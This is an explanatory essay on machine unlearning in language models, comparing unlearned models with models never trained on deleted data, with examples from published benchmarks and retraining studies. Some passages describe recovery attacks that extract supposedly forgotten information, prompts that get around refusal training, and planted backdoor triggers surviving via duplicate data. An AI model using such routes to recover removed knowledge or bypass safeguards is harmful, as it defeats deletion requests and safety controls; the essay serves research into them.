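# Whether facts a never-trained model could infer should count as unlearning failures

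## What unlearning is and what it is compared with

Machine unlearning is the removal of information from an AI model after its developer has trained it. For example, a language model's training documents might include a woman's personnel file, which gives her phone number and the country she lives in. She asks the developer to delete the file, and the developer alters the model to remove the file's contents. A second model, built in the same way but without the file, could not infer her phone number, because the phone company assigned it at random. It might still infer the country from other documents that mention her employer and city.

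If the altered model still gives the phone number, it almost certainly retains some of the file, because a blind guess at seven random digits has a one in ten million chance of being right. Still giving the country is much weaker evidence of this, and researchers disagree about whether it counts as an unlearning failure.

### Training data, weights and models

A developer trains a language model on a very large body of text, the training data, by repeatedly adjusting the model's weights so that it predicts the text better. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine what the model outputs for a given input. No single weight holds the woman's file, because each document slightly changes a great many weights, which many other documents also change. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses that deleting information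 from a model is therefore unlike deleting an entry from a database, because the information has no identifiable location.

The forget set is the documents or examples whose influence the developer wants to remove, here the personnel file. The retain set is the rest of the training data. Training on both sets produces the original model, and applying an unlearning method to that model produces the unlearned model. Training with the same recipe on the retain set alone produces the never-trained model, so called because it was never trained on the forget set. Many papers call it the "retrained" or "retain" model.

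Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, describes the usual aim in terms of this last model: the unlearned model should be equivalent to it, or at least behave like it. (The formal definition compares probability distributions over models, since two training runs on the same data never give quite the same weights.)

### Retraining and its cost

Researchers often call retraining from scratch without the forget set the "gold standard" of unlearning. A document that was never in the training data cannot have affected the weights, so no separate proof of its removal is needed. Bogen and colleagues put the phrase in quotation marks because retraining addresses only what the deleted documents contain. The new model can still infer whatever the remaining documents imply about the woman.

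Retraining a large model to remove one personnel file would be prohibitively expensive. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5, and its current trend figures show training costs growing 3.5-fold a year. Developers would also have to retrain repeatedly as new requests arrived. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice and Bob, whose deletion requests arrive 31 days apart. They read European law as giving the developer 30 days for each request, so it cannot hold Alice's until Bob's arrives and retrain once for both. Liu suggests that lawmakers could set deadlines long enough for developers to batch requests into the periodic retraining that many already do. Developers would still have to find the material to remove, and locating every reference to Harry Potter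 in a trillion tokens (the word fragments in which developers count text) is a lot of work.

A developer can keep the guarantee with less retraining by splitting the training data into separate parts, training one model on each part, and combining their answers. Deleting a document then requires retraining only the model whose part contained it. But the split must be planned before training starts, so the method doesn't help with existing models, and it is a poor fit for large models, which benefit from training on everything at once.

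Most work on language models therefore uses approximate methods, which start from the original model and alter its weights. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the forget set less likely. It takes very little compute compared with retraining, but it can also destroy much of what the model should keep. When Lee and colleagues ran plain gradient ascent, the models scored zero on questions about the forget set and on most of what they were supposed to keep.

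Because retraining is expensive, researchers usually have a never-trained model only in small experiments. They take a base model that someone else has already trained and fine-tune two copies of it (train each a little further), one on both sets and the other on the retain set alone. For information that a commercial model learned during its main training run, there is normally no never-trained model. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) recommend that evaluators then use the best available stand-in, such as a smaller retraining study, and state openly what it does and does not approximate.

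### Why developers want to remove information

One reason is a person's deletion request, as in the example. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies erase their personal data. Machine learning researchers commonly read the article as covering trained models as well as stored files, though Bogen and colleagues note that this reading is still disputed. Copyright holders make similar demands about books and news articles.

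The other main reason for unlearning is to remove knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm, for instance by building a biological weapon. Developers already train models to refuse requests for it, but users find prompts that get around this training. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that unlearning offers stronger protection, since a model that lacks the knowledge can't reveal it even when a prompt gets around the refusal training.

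In the first case the developer can, in principle, start from a list of documents, but in the second it starts from a subject. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that a request may name no part of the training data, because a fact or a capability can derive from records that nobody has identified. The problem of the woman's country is more serious here. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a high school chemistry curriculum, which contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules. Stripping a model of high school chemistry, however, would remove far more than anyone intended.

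Liu groups dangerous knowledge with toxicity and outdated facts as model flaws a developer would like to correct, and thinks correcting them does not require the strict guarantees that a legal deletion request may need. That seems right for outdated facts but is harder to accept for knowledge about weapons, where one successful recovery might be enough to cause the harm.

### Removal and suppression

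A developer could also respond to the woman by training the model to reply "I don't know" whenever someone asks for her number, or by placing a filter between the model and its users. These are forms of suppression, which makes the model less likely to output the information without removing it from the weights. A filter for her number may even require the developer to keep a copy of it to match against.

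Yoon and colleagues collect cases in which supposedly forgotten information reappeared after someone paraphrased the question, asked it in another language, trained the model a little further, or stored its weights at lower numerical precision. A deliberate attempt to recover such information is called a recovery attack. It targets residual memorization, meaning information from the forget set that is still in the weights. A model's failure to output the phone number is therefore weak evidence that the number has been removed.

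A model can still produce a fact about a person after that person's records have been completely removed. Bogen and colleagues describe a model that a developer has retrained from scratch without one person's records but with the records of many similar people. When a user types in the person's demographic details and address, the model correctly guesses a fact about that person's health. The new model contains nothing from the deleted records, so it inferred the fact from retained knowledge and the prompt.

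One standard privacy check, the membership inference test, measures the probability a model assigns to a text, since models usually assign higher probability to text from their training data than to new text. An unlearning method that pushes too hard makes the model assign the forget set a far lower probability than ordinary unseen text. Lee and colleagues call this over-unlearning and count it as a privacy leak, because an outsider can tell from the abnormally low probability that the text was once in the training data.

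### Three benchmarks

Much of the evidence on unlearning comes from three public test suites, and they do not all use the same yardstick.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 fictional authors invented by GPT-4, with 20 questions and answers about each, so that a model could learn about them only from this dataset. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 authors, try to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them, and check whether the result favours true answers over false ones to the same degree as a model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. GPT-4 chose each name to suit the author's birthplace, gender and year of birth, so a model never trained on an author could still infer something about these facts from a question that contains the name.

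MUSE uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Lee and colleagues score an unlearned model on six criteria, including whether it can still recite the text, whether it can still answer questions about it, and whether a membership inference test can detect that the text was in its training data. They also report results for a model that was never trained on the text.

WMDP consists of several thousand four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions to be close to dangerous knowledge without containing it, so the score is a proxy for that knowledge. Unlearning succeeds on this benchmark if accuracy on these questions falls with little loss on general tests. Yoon and colleagues object that this measures suppression of a capability, because the benchmark doesn't define a set of deleted data or include a never-trained model.

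### The dispute

One side judges an unlearned model by what a model never trained on the forget set would do. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, explain that under the classic definition of unlearning, the unlearned model should get an item right if the never-trained model does. Unlearning has to remove only the knowledge that training on the forget set added. On this view, it is a failure if the unlearned model still gives the woman's phone number, but not if it still names her country, provided that the never-trained model would have named the country about as readily. If the unlearned model could no longer work out the country, unlearning would have removed too much.

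The other side's test is whether anyone can still obtain the fact. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024), a fact counts as deeply unlearned only if it no longer follows from the facts that the model keeps. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) takes up the same requirement and criticizes TOFU and MUSE for overlooking whether related knowledge can reconstruct what the method removed. By this standard the country is also a failure, even though a model trained without the file would have inferred it too. A person hiding from a violent former partner is little safer because the model inferred where she lives instead of memorizing it.

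In MUSE, Lee and colleagues write that an unlearned model should ideally behave as if it had never seen the forget set, and also that it should be incapable of answering questions about it. Their results show that these two standards can rank methods differently. On questions about the deleted news articles, with answers scored from 0 to 100 by their overlap in wording with the correct answer, the original model scored 63.9 and the never-trained model scored 33.1. Gradient ascent combined with further training on the retain set lowered the original model's score to 31.0. Who's Harry Potter, a method named after the books it was first used on, lowered it to 21.2, with about equal damage to retained knowledge. On these questions, the first method did better if the goal is to match the never-trained model, and the second did better if the goal is to leave as little as possible that anyone can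 still get out. The 33.1 is an imperfect measure of inference, since two answers can share words without sharing the fact, but the ranking still reverses.

Anyone who tests an unlearned model has to choose a recovery threshold, the amount of recovered information above which unlearning counts as a failure. If the model is compared with a never-trained model, the threshold for the woman's country is near the never-trained model's success rate, which could be close to 100 percent. If the fact has to be unobtainable, the threshold is no higher than the success rate of a blind guess.

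## The argument for comparing with a model that never saw the data

The argument for comparing with a never-trained model starts from a formal definition of deletion, which limits how far an unlearned model may differ from a never-trained one in either direction.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Training is partly random because the starting weights and the order of the documents vary, so a recipe and its data determine a probability distribution over models, not a single model. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) defines a deletion operation as a procedure whose output has exactly the same distribution as a model retrained without the deleted item, provided that whoever picks the item does so independently of the trained model. Researchers now call this exact unlearning. Retraining from scratch achieves it trivially, and the paper compares retraining to the one-time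 pad, a cipher that is perfectly secure but impractical.

The approximate version allows a small gap. Let R be any set of possible models, for example all those that name the woman's country when someone asks. Let Q(R) be the probability that retraining on the retain set produces a model in R, and let P(R) be the probability that training on everything and then unlearning produces one. A method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if both of these hold for every R:

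P(R) ≤ e^ε × Q(R) + δ

Q(R) ≤ e^ε × P(R) + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so neither probability can exceed the other by more than about 10.5 percent. Delta (δ) adds a fixed allowance for rare cases where the ratio is larger. Setting both to zero gives exact unlearning. The form comes from differential privacy, a standard way of limiting how much one person's data can affect a published result. In *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) used this form to score a competition in which nearly 1,200 teams tried to delete people's photographs from a model that estimates age.

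If 90 percent of retrained models name the woman's country, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, between about 89 and 91 percent of unlearned models have to name it too. The range is this narrow because the inequalities also apply to the models that fail to name it. Almost no retrained model gives the phone number, and multiplying such a small probability by 1.105 barely changes it, so in practice δ alone sets the limit. With δ = 0.01, a method could leave the number in one out of a hundred unlearned models and still qualify, which is a good reason to set δ far lower.

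### Measuring what the file added

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed a measure of how much a single training example contributes to a model's answer on that same example:

memorization score = Pr(correct answer, with the example in training) − Pr(correct answer, without it)

Both probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. Feldman counts an answer as memorized if the score exceeds some fixed value, such as 0.5. He wrote the definition for classifiers, and Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) illustrate it with a photograph of a cat mislabelled as a chair. A model can learn to label that photograph "chair", but only if the photograph was in its training data, so the score is close to 1.

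Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model gives the woman's country and her phone number from the personnel file 95 percent of the time each. A never-trained model gives the country 90 percent of the time and the phone number practically never. The country scores 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, and the phone number scores 0.95 − 0.00 = 0.95. The original model does equally well on both questions, so we need the comparison with the never-trained model to see that the file contributed almost everything to the phone number answer and very little to the country answer.

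*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) objects to calling this memorization. A model that fits its training data well gets nearly every training example right, so most of the variation in the score comes from the term for models that never saw the example, and the score in effect measures how well a model generalizes to that example. The paper instead measures how accurately a network predicts randomly assigned labels, since generalization can't help with those. On a standard set of small photographs, the two measures did not correlate.

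The objection matters for the country. The score of 0.05 measures how much the file changed the answer, so it can be low even if the original model stored the file's sentence about where the woman lives, word for word, alongside other material from which it could have inferred the country. Exact unlearning would have to remove that sentence too, because a model retrained without the file would not have stored it. So when an unlearned model names the country about as often as a never-trained one, that isn't a sign of failure, but it doesn't prove that the unlearning succeeded.

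### The argument and its premises

Unlearning should undo the influence of the forget set, which is the difference that training on it made. Anything a never-trained model can also do is not part of that difference. So if an unlearned model names the woman's country about as often as a never-trained model would, naming it is not a failure.

Unlearning should arguably aim to undo the data's influence, because a deletion request withdraws permission to use that data. When the woman withdraws her file, the developer gives up what it gained from the file but keeps what it learned from her employer's website. If it had to give that up too, her request would apply to documents that belong to other people.

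Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, question the aim of matching a model that never saw the data on privacy grounds. Suppose a company publishes the median of five salaries, which are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 thousand, so the published figure is 50. Alice, who earns 70, asks the company to delete her entry, and it recomputes the median as if she had never taken part. If the company takes the lower of the two middle values, the new figure is 40, which is the salary of someone who didn't request a deletion. Cohen and colleagues also prove that an algorithm can perform some tasks once with strong privacy, but that perfect retraining on those tasks lets an attacker reconstruct almost the whole dataset. The attacker only needs to control a very small number of entries and delete them one at a time.

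These attacks depend on someone seeing the output both before and after a deletion. They are a good reason not to equate "as if retrained" with "private", but they don't show that the country should count as a failure. The leak comes from the change between the two outputs and would occur even if the remaining documents implied nothing about Alice.

Even if influence is a difference, it may not be visible in a finished model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, compare training to building a Lego castle from blocks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical blocks and one wants hers back, the builder can give her the other friend's unused block and leave the castle as it is. With real models, Thudi and colleagues found batches of other training examples that changed the weights in nearly the same way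 as the batch containing the deleted example. A developer could use this to present the original, unchanged weights as the product of training without that example. They conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, which an auditor has to inspect because the weights alone can't establish it.

They take this to invalidate every approximate definition, which seems too strong. It does mean that no one can certify a deletion by showing that some dataset without the file could have led to these weights. A definition in terms of distributions holds up better, because it depends on how often ordinary retraining would produce such a model, and ordinary retraining would almost never produce one that recites the phone number.

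Duplicates are a separate difficulty. If the training data contain two copies of the personnel file and the request covers only one, removing that copy changes almost nothing. Measured this way, each copy appears to have almost no influence, even though the model learned the phone number from them. The argument therefore depends on how completely the forget set lists the documents that contain the number.

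The remaining premise, about what a never-trained model can also do, is close to true by definition, provided "can also do" covers more than getting the answer right. If the unlearned model still names the country 95 percent of the time and the never-trained model does so 90 percent of the time, a small part of the file's influence remains. Wording matters too, because a never-trained model may know the fact but not the sentence the file used to state it. An unlearned model that reproduces that sentence has kept something it should have lost.

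A good answer after deletion also doesn't show that the deleted record had little effect. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, tested this on models that predict a property of crystals, using a database of 44,344 structures. They compared two ways of fitting the model. One had lower error on deleted crystals, yet its predictions changed more than the other's in over half of the deletion requests.

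### Reserving the word for deletion

Yoon and colleagues defend the comparison with a never-trained model at length, in a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They want researchers to use "machine unlearning" only where there is a precisely specified forget set, and to judge the result by how close it comes to retraining on everything else. They don't insist on ε and δ, and accept other measures of distance between models or between their outputs, as long as the reference stays the same. Other interventions would get other names. Besides suppression, these include editing, which replaces one fact with another, and obfuscation, which scrambles a model's internal representations so that its answers become useless. (Triantafillou and colleagues want a similar separation but call the removal of listed examples "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept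 or behaviour.)

Much of their case rests on what they call derived capabilities, meaning skills or habits that a model acquired from the forget set and that extend beyond its examples. Suppose a developer trains a model on worked solutions to mathematics problems that another company's model produced, against that company's terms of use, and the model gets better at mathematics in general. Later the developer has to make the model unlearn the solutions. It could train the model to refuse those particular problems, and a test made up of those problems would show complete success, even though the model would keep the general improvement in mathematics that the developer obtained without permission.

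Yoon and colleagues would test the unlearned model on new problems and compare it with a never-trained one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the original model solves 60 percent of the new problems and the never-trained model 40 percent. The unlearned model should then fall to about 40 percent. Staying at 60 percent would be a failure even if the model never repeats a line of the unauthorized solutions, while falling to 10 percent would destroy ability that the developer obtained legitimately. This standard is therefore lenient about the country but strict about gains that a test of recitation would not detect.

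They make the same point about poisoned data, where an attacker plants a few training examples that cause a model to misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger. The developer has to find out whether the trigger still works, not whether the model can recite those examples.

The paper also considers the objection that a retrained model is the wrong reference. Without the deleted evidence, such a model may invent a plausible wrong answer, or it may still give the right one if the same information appears elsewhere in the retain set. Yoon and colleagues accept both points but reply that unlearning does not guarantee that a model will answer accurately or decline to answer. If the retain set contains the information, a correctly unlearned model should be able to use it. A developer who still wants the model to withhold it is making a policy choice, and should describe and test it as one.

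This is consistent, but reserving a word for one goal doesn't show that meeting that goal is what the developer owes the person who made the request.

Their answer to the complaint that nobody can afford to train the reference model is more convincing. They argue that this difficulty doesn't change what unlearning should be measured against, and that substituting an easier target only hides which guarantee a developer is offering. As stand-ins, they accept a smaller retraining study or a copy of the model saved just before the forget set entered training.

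Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, raise a harder version of the complaint. They fine-tuned copies of a base model on the same four datasets, changing only where the future forget set came in the order, and then ran the same unlearning procedure on each copy. They did this with models of 1 billion to 14 billion weights. The copies soon diverged. Their loss of accuracy on school mathematics problems varied by over 20 percent with the order of training, and unlearning was usually slowest when the model had learned the forget set last. For a simplified linear model, they prove that the predictions of two such copies drift apart exponentially as gradient ascent continues, so the copies can't both end up close to one retrained model.

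The result covers methods that use only the forget set, not those that also use the retain set or plan for deletion during training. It also assumes a single retrained model as the target for every copy. If "the same recipe" includes the order of the training stages, copies with different histories have different never-trained counterparts, which removes part of the difficulty. A practical problem remains, because a developer who doesn't know a model's training history can't say which reference the model should match.

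### Doing worse than the never-trained model

The definition has two inequalities because unlearning can make an outcome either more or less likely than it would be if the model had never seen the data. If an unlearned model always refuses to name the woman's country, the probability of getting an unlearned model that names it is zero, while the probability of getting a never-trained model that does is 0.90. With these values, the ε term in Q(R) ≤ e^ε × P(R) + δ vanishes, leaving 0.90 ≤ δ. The method can then meet the definition only if δ is at least 0.90, whatever the value of ε, and a δ that large would guarantee almost nothing.

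Polat and colleagues work out the less extreme cases. They call a retrained model's error on a deleted item the "deletion floor", and prove how far an unlearned model's error can move from it for given values of ε and δ. Suppose δ is zero and never-trained models get the country wrong 10 percent of the time. A method that raises the error to 50 percent then meets the definition only if the definition lets probabilities differ by a factor of at least five, which means an ε of at least the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.6.

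A retrained model's error on a deleted record can be low even when very little related material remains. In simulated data, Polat and colleagues deleted records that had no close relatives in the dataset and found a median error of 0.326 after retraining, on a scale where 1 is the model's ordinary test error. When a single relative remained, the median error was 0.041. A developer who required a large error on such a record would be requiring more than retraining produces.

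Existing unlearning methods for language models often remove too much and too little at the same time. In *DUSK*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them in different styles. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document also covers 12 others who appear nowhere else. The researchers trained a model on all five documents and then tried to make it unlearn one. The scores below measure overlap in wording with the correct answers, from 0 to 100.

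| Model | Facts that the other documents also state | Facts found only in the removed document |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.6 | 83.8 |
| Never-trained model | 98.3 | 5.2 |
| Nine unlearning methods | 33.5 to 74.0 | 24.3 to 55.1 |

All nine methods damaged the shared facts, which the never-trained model gave almost perfectly, and all nine left far more of the removed document's own facts than they should have. Some of the damage comes from the experiment's design, because Jeung and colleagues ran each method until its score on facts found only in the retained documents fell below 70. But most methods damaged the shared facts more than they damaged the facts found only in the retained documents. This case is also simpler than the woman's country, because the retained documents state the shared facts outright and the model doesn't have to infer them. Unlearning methods that cannot spare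 a fact stated in four other documents are unlikely to spare one that the model has to infer.

Excessive forgetting can also harm the person it is supposed to protect. Lee and colleagues give the example of a patient whose record a hospital removes from a diagnostic model. An outsider who can tell that the record was once in the training data can connect the patient with the disease. Similarly, if the model infers where each of the woman's colleagues lives but refuses to do so for her, the refusal suggests that she asked for a deletion.

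By this standard, a refusal or a score of zero is a success only if a never-trained model would also refuse or score zero. A score near zero is therefore right for the phone number but 90 points too low for the country. A benchmark that simply rewards low scores on the forget set will favour the method that scores furthest below the never-trained model.

### The objection from disclosure

People who ask for removal mostly care about what others can find out, not whether a model memorized the fact or inferred it. Lee and colleagues require that a model be unable to answer questions about the removed text. They present this as something data owners expect, and they make no exception for answers the model could have reached some other way.

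Yoon and colleagues agree that preventing disclosure is a valuable goal and often a sufficient one, but they reply that it is different from deletion and needs its own name and test. A filter can prevent disclosure without deleting anything, while a model retrained without the file can still infer the fact and disclose it. An evaluator can test for disclosure by counting how often determined people extract the fact, whatever its origin, but testing for deletion also requires the never-trained model's answers.

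If the goal is to prevent disclosure, someone also has to decide which related statements the model must withhold. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that has to forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Developers of different products could reasonably give different answers. When the forget set is listed and the training recipe is fixed, the answer depends on what retraining without that set would produce, not on what anyone prefers.

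The law does not always favour the same goal. Bogen and colleagues point out that a deletion request under European law might have nothing to do with a model's outputs, and that suppressing outputs would probably not satisfy a statute that requires the removal of training data. In other cases, suppression may be enough.

The reply is right that no single score can measure both goals. Yoon and colleagues would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term, so long as researchers add a qualifier and say which guarantee they mean. But separating the goals doesn't solve the woman's problem. A developer could truthfully tell her that it has deleted her file while the model still reveals which country she lives in to anyone who asks, so she needs to know which of the two guarantees she has been promised.

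## Which documents the never-trained model must have missed

Comparing an unlearned model with a never-trained one gives a definite answer only after someone decides which documents the never-trained model missed. If a woman's personnel file is the only document about her, there is nothing to decide. Usually, though, other documents repeat or imply its contents, and whether the unlearned model passes can depend on whether the never-trained model's training data included them.

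### One fact in three documents

Suppose the file says that the woman lives in Portugal and gives her phone number. The training data also include a near-copy of the file, an older export that gives both facts in almost the same words but has a different layout. A third document, her employer's newsletter, says only that she cycles to the Lisbon office every morning. Her deletion request lists only the file.

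A narrow reference is a never-trained model that missed only the listed documents. In this example its training data included the near-copy, so it gives her phone number nearly as often as the original model does. A broad reference missed every document that expresses the fact, including the near-copy, so it can't give the number except by a lucky guess. Whether it should also have missed the newsletter is unclear, because the newsletter implies the country without stating it. With invented percentages, the possibilities look like this:

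| Documents the never-trained model missed | Gives the phone number | Names the country |
|---|---|---|
| The file (narrow reference) | 93 | 94 |
| The file and the near-copy (broad reference, if only statements count) | 0 | 90 |
| The file, the near-copy and the newsletter (broad reference, if implications count too) | 0 | 15 |

Suppose an unlearned model gives the phone number 93 percent of the time and the country 90 percent of the time. Compared with the narrow reference, it looks about right on both, even though almost anyone who asks can get her number. Compared with the model in the second row, it fails on the phone number but passes on the country. Compared with the model in the third row, it fails on both.

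The woman can't search the training data and may not know that the older export exists. This weakens one possible defense of the narrow reference, that she should have listed the near-copy too. The developer can search the data, but how thoroughly it should search depends on what it owes her, and we can't learn that by training a reference model.

### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that research on unlearning has mixed up these two references. They start from statisticians' distinction between training, which reduces a model's errors on a fixed list of examples, and learning, which reduces its errors on new examples of the same kind. They want a matching pair of terms for reversing each process.

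Let D be the training data, A the training procedure, U the unlearning method and S the forget set. Let S_full be the set of all examples in D that capture some concept or behaviour. S contains at least a few representative examples from S_full. The sign "\" means "without", and "≈" means that the two sides are nearly the same probability distribution over models.

Untraining: U(A(D), S, D) ≈ A(D \ S)

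Unlearning: U(A(D), S, D) ≈ A(D \ S_full)

For untraining, closeness has the usual meaning in terms of ε and δ. The definition of unlearning leaves the measure of closeness open and is presented as a sketch. Both definitions have the same left-hand side, so the method receives the same forget set either way. To unlearn, however, it has to generalize from that set and remove the influence of examples outside it.

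Their illustration is a dataset of shapes that the original model classifies perfectly. The forget set contains one star and two circles, and the remaining data contain several more circles but few stars. After untraining, the model still classifies the two circles correctly, since it can learn about circles from the remaining data, but it gets the star wrong. After unlearning, it gets every circle and star wrong, including those outside the forget set.

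What untraining does to a model depends on how much the forget set affected it. Besides Feldman's memorization score, which measures an example's effect on the model's answer to that same example, they use a measure of its effect on the answer to a different one:

cross-influence of i on j = Pr(correct on j, with i in training) − Pr(correct on j, without i)

If the forget set has little influence on the model's answers, whether about its own contents or anything else, untraining leaves the model as it is. This is roughly the situation with the woman's country. If the forget set strongly affects only the answers about its own contents, the model loses only those answers, as it would with a phone number that appears in a single document. If it strongly affects both, untraining also damages answers to other questions, as it would with a set of worked mathematics solutions that had improved the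 model's mathematics in general.

Untraining a set of examples and unlearning the concept behind them require the same thing when the forget set contains every instance of the concept. The two goals differ most clearly when the forget set contains only examples that the model didn't memorize. A model retrained without those examples would behave the same, so untraining them should change almost nothing, but unlearning the concept could take a large change.

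Differential privacy limits the effect of any single record, so a model trained with it already meets the definition of untraining for one deleted record before the developer does anything. The guarantee weakens as the forget set grows. In the simplest version, ε for k records is k times ε for one, so a limit of 0.1 per record becomes 1 for ten records. The probability of any given training result can then differ by a factor of about 2.7 depending on whether those ten records were included. Yet the same model may have learned a concept very well from thousands of records, each of which had little effect. To unlearn the concept, the developer would have to remove what the model learned from all of them.

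This affects which tests make sense. A membership inference test may find no sign that a developer trained a model on the forget set, which is good evidence of untraining, even though the model still knows the subject from other examples. Triantafillou and colleagues also discuss a finding that a model treated with gradient ascent or a related method stops producing the exact sentence it was supposed to forget, but can produce a paraphrase containing the same unwanted information. The method has failed if the goal was to remove the concept, but may not have failed if the goal was to undo training on that sentence. They note that nobody had asked which of these goals such methods ought to meet. They also cite work on corrupted training data in which methods designed for a complete list of the bad examples fail badly when the developer has found only some of them.

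Under the broad reference, the unlearned model must do no better than a model retrained without any of the circles or stars. The drawing is based on the assumption that the retrained model gets them all wrong, but the definition doesn't require that. If the newsletter about cycling to the Lisbon office doesn't count as an instance of the concept, a model can independently infer Portugal from it and still be correctly unlearned, although recalling the near-copy would be a failure.

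Triantafillou and colleagues admit that S_full is often impossible to write down. A few examples don't determine which concept they are examples of. The personnel file could stand for facts about this woman, the company's staff records, or home addresses in general, and each would give a different set to remove. Researchers who work on a large model that someone else trained usually can't inspect its training data, so their forget set may not even have been part of it. Some capabilities may have no such set. An image model's ability to detect edges, the boundaries between objects, can come from many different training images, and no particular subset is the natural one to leave out. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude such capabilities from their definition.

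Yoon and colleagues, who would reserve "machine unlearning" for the narrow reference, give a similar example. A request to forget Stephen King could cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. They consider this choice, like the one about Paris and the Eiffel Tower, a matter of policy rather than deletion.

The two papers use opposite vocabularies, but they would test in the same way once someone has settled which documents belong in S_full. The broad reference is then just the narrow reference for a longer list. The papers differ on whether extending the list is part of the unlearning method's job.

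### Text that a model completes after its deletion

The choice of reference would matter little if models retrained without the deleted text seldom reproduced it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by retraining models, which most unlearning researchers can't afford to do.

Researchers trained four models from scratch, the largest with 2.8 billion weights, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. The models used the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. The researchers gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. Each model correctly completed between about 77,000 and 176,000 of these 50-token sequences, and larger models completed more. The researchers then deleted those sequences from the training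 data, trained a new model of each size from scratch, and repeated the check.

The number of sequences the new models could still complete depended on what counted as a copy. The researchers slid a 50-token window along the training text and deleted the text inside it whenever it matched a listed sequence. The loosest filter required all 50 tokens to match, while the stricter ones required only a shared run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens.

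| Match that triggers deletion | Training text kept | Listed sequences the retrained models still completed |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 tokens | 99.95% | 40.1% to 47.9% |
| A run of 20 tokens | 99.4% | 8.0% to 9.8% |
| A run of 10 tokens | 98.4% | 2.5% to 4.0% |
| A run of 5 tokens | 69% | 1.0% to 1.8% |

The ranges cover the four model sizes. The 47.9 percent comes from the smallest model, and the other three models all gave figures close to 40 percent. The rows are in effect a series of references ordered from narrow to broad.

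The surviving sequences don't support reading the first row as evidence that models can infer 40 percent of deleted text. Many came from web templates, such as surname-history pages and the citation notices on study guides, which recur across a site with a name or date changed. Another was the opening of the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. The filter had removed the exact passage, but other pages quoted it with an ellipsis or a missing comma, so the 50 tokens never matched. The researchers ran a compute-intensive search for near-copies of six randomly chosen survivors, two from each of the three looser filters, and found near-copies of all six.

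Under the strictest filter, the survivors were mostly simple patterns, such as the letters of the alphabet, the ten times table and consecutive calendar dates. One was a list of the first US presidents with their terms of office. Counting wouldn't produce those names and dates, so the model presumably learned them from pages with different wording. Liu and colleagues report finding no survivor that required more than rebuilding a text from its near-copies or continuing a recognizable pattern.

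Six sequences are a small sample of tens of thousands, and these models are tiny by the standards of 2026, so the experiment doesn't show how much a current model might infer. The 40 percent figure also doesn't apply to documents in general, because the researchers selected sequences that a model could already recite. Models tend to recite text that appears many times, which is the text most likely to have near-copies. The result would probably be very different for a personnel file with no duplicate.

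The drop from the first row to the second supports their account. For the model with 1.6 billion weights, changing the deletion criterion from exact matches to runs of 20 tokens removed only about another half a percent of the training text, yet it eliminated four-fifths of the surviving completions. Such a small deletion would hardly have changed the model's general knowledge of English or American law. The last row is harder to interpret, because removing almost a third of the text could have weakened the model in other ways.

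Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the exact-match part of the experiment while retraining OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, on 210 billion tokens. They removed every exact copy of 1,000 sequences that the original model had been able to complete. The retrained model still completed 74.4 percent of them, according to the main text (an appendix says only that the figure was above 60 percent). Software licences and genealogy boilerplate were common among the texts the original model had memorized. Both exist in many slightly different versions, which may explain why the figure is higher than the first experiment's. The replication confirms that a model can still complete many sequences after their exact copies are deleted. Bordt and Pawelczyk tried no stricter filters, so it can't show how quickly the completions would disappear under stricter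 ones.

Other work supports the idea that a model learns much the same thing from near-copies as from exact ones. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted artificial 100-token sequences into books and trained a language model on them. They measured memorization by how well a membership inference test could tell these sequences from unseen ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test scored 0.90 with ten exact copies and 0.87 with four tokens replaced in each repetition. With about a third of the tokens replaced, it still scored 0.68, against 0.59 for a sequence that appeared only once. They also searched The Pile, a widely used training dataset, and found that almost 30 percent of its duplicated sequences had at least one near-copy with four or fewer tokens changed.

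A planted trigger gives a clearer test because it is arbitrary, like a phone number, and a model can't infer it from other facts. In *Data Duplication* (2025), an image classifier was retrained from scratch without the deleted images, yet it responded to a trigger planted in them 99.6 percent of the time because duplicates in the remaining data carried the same trigger.

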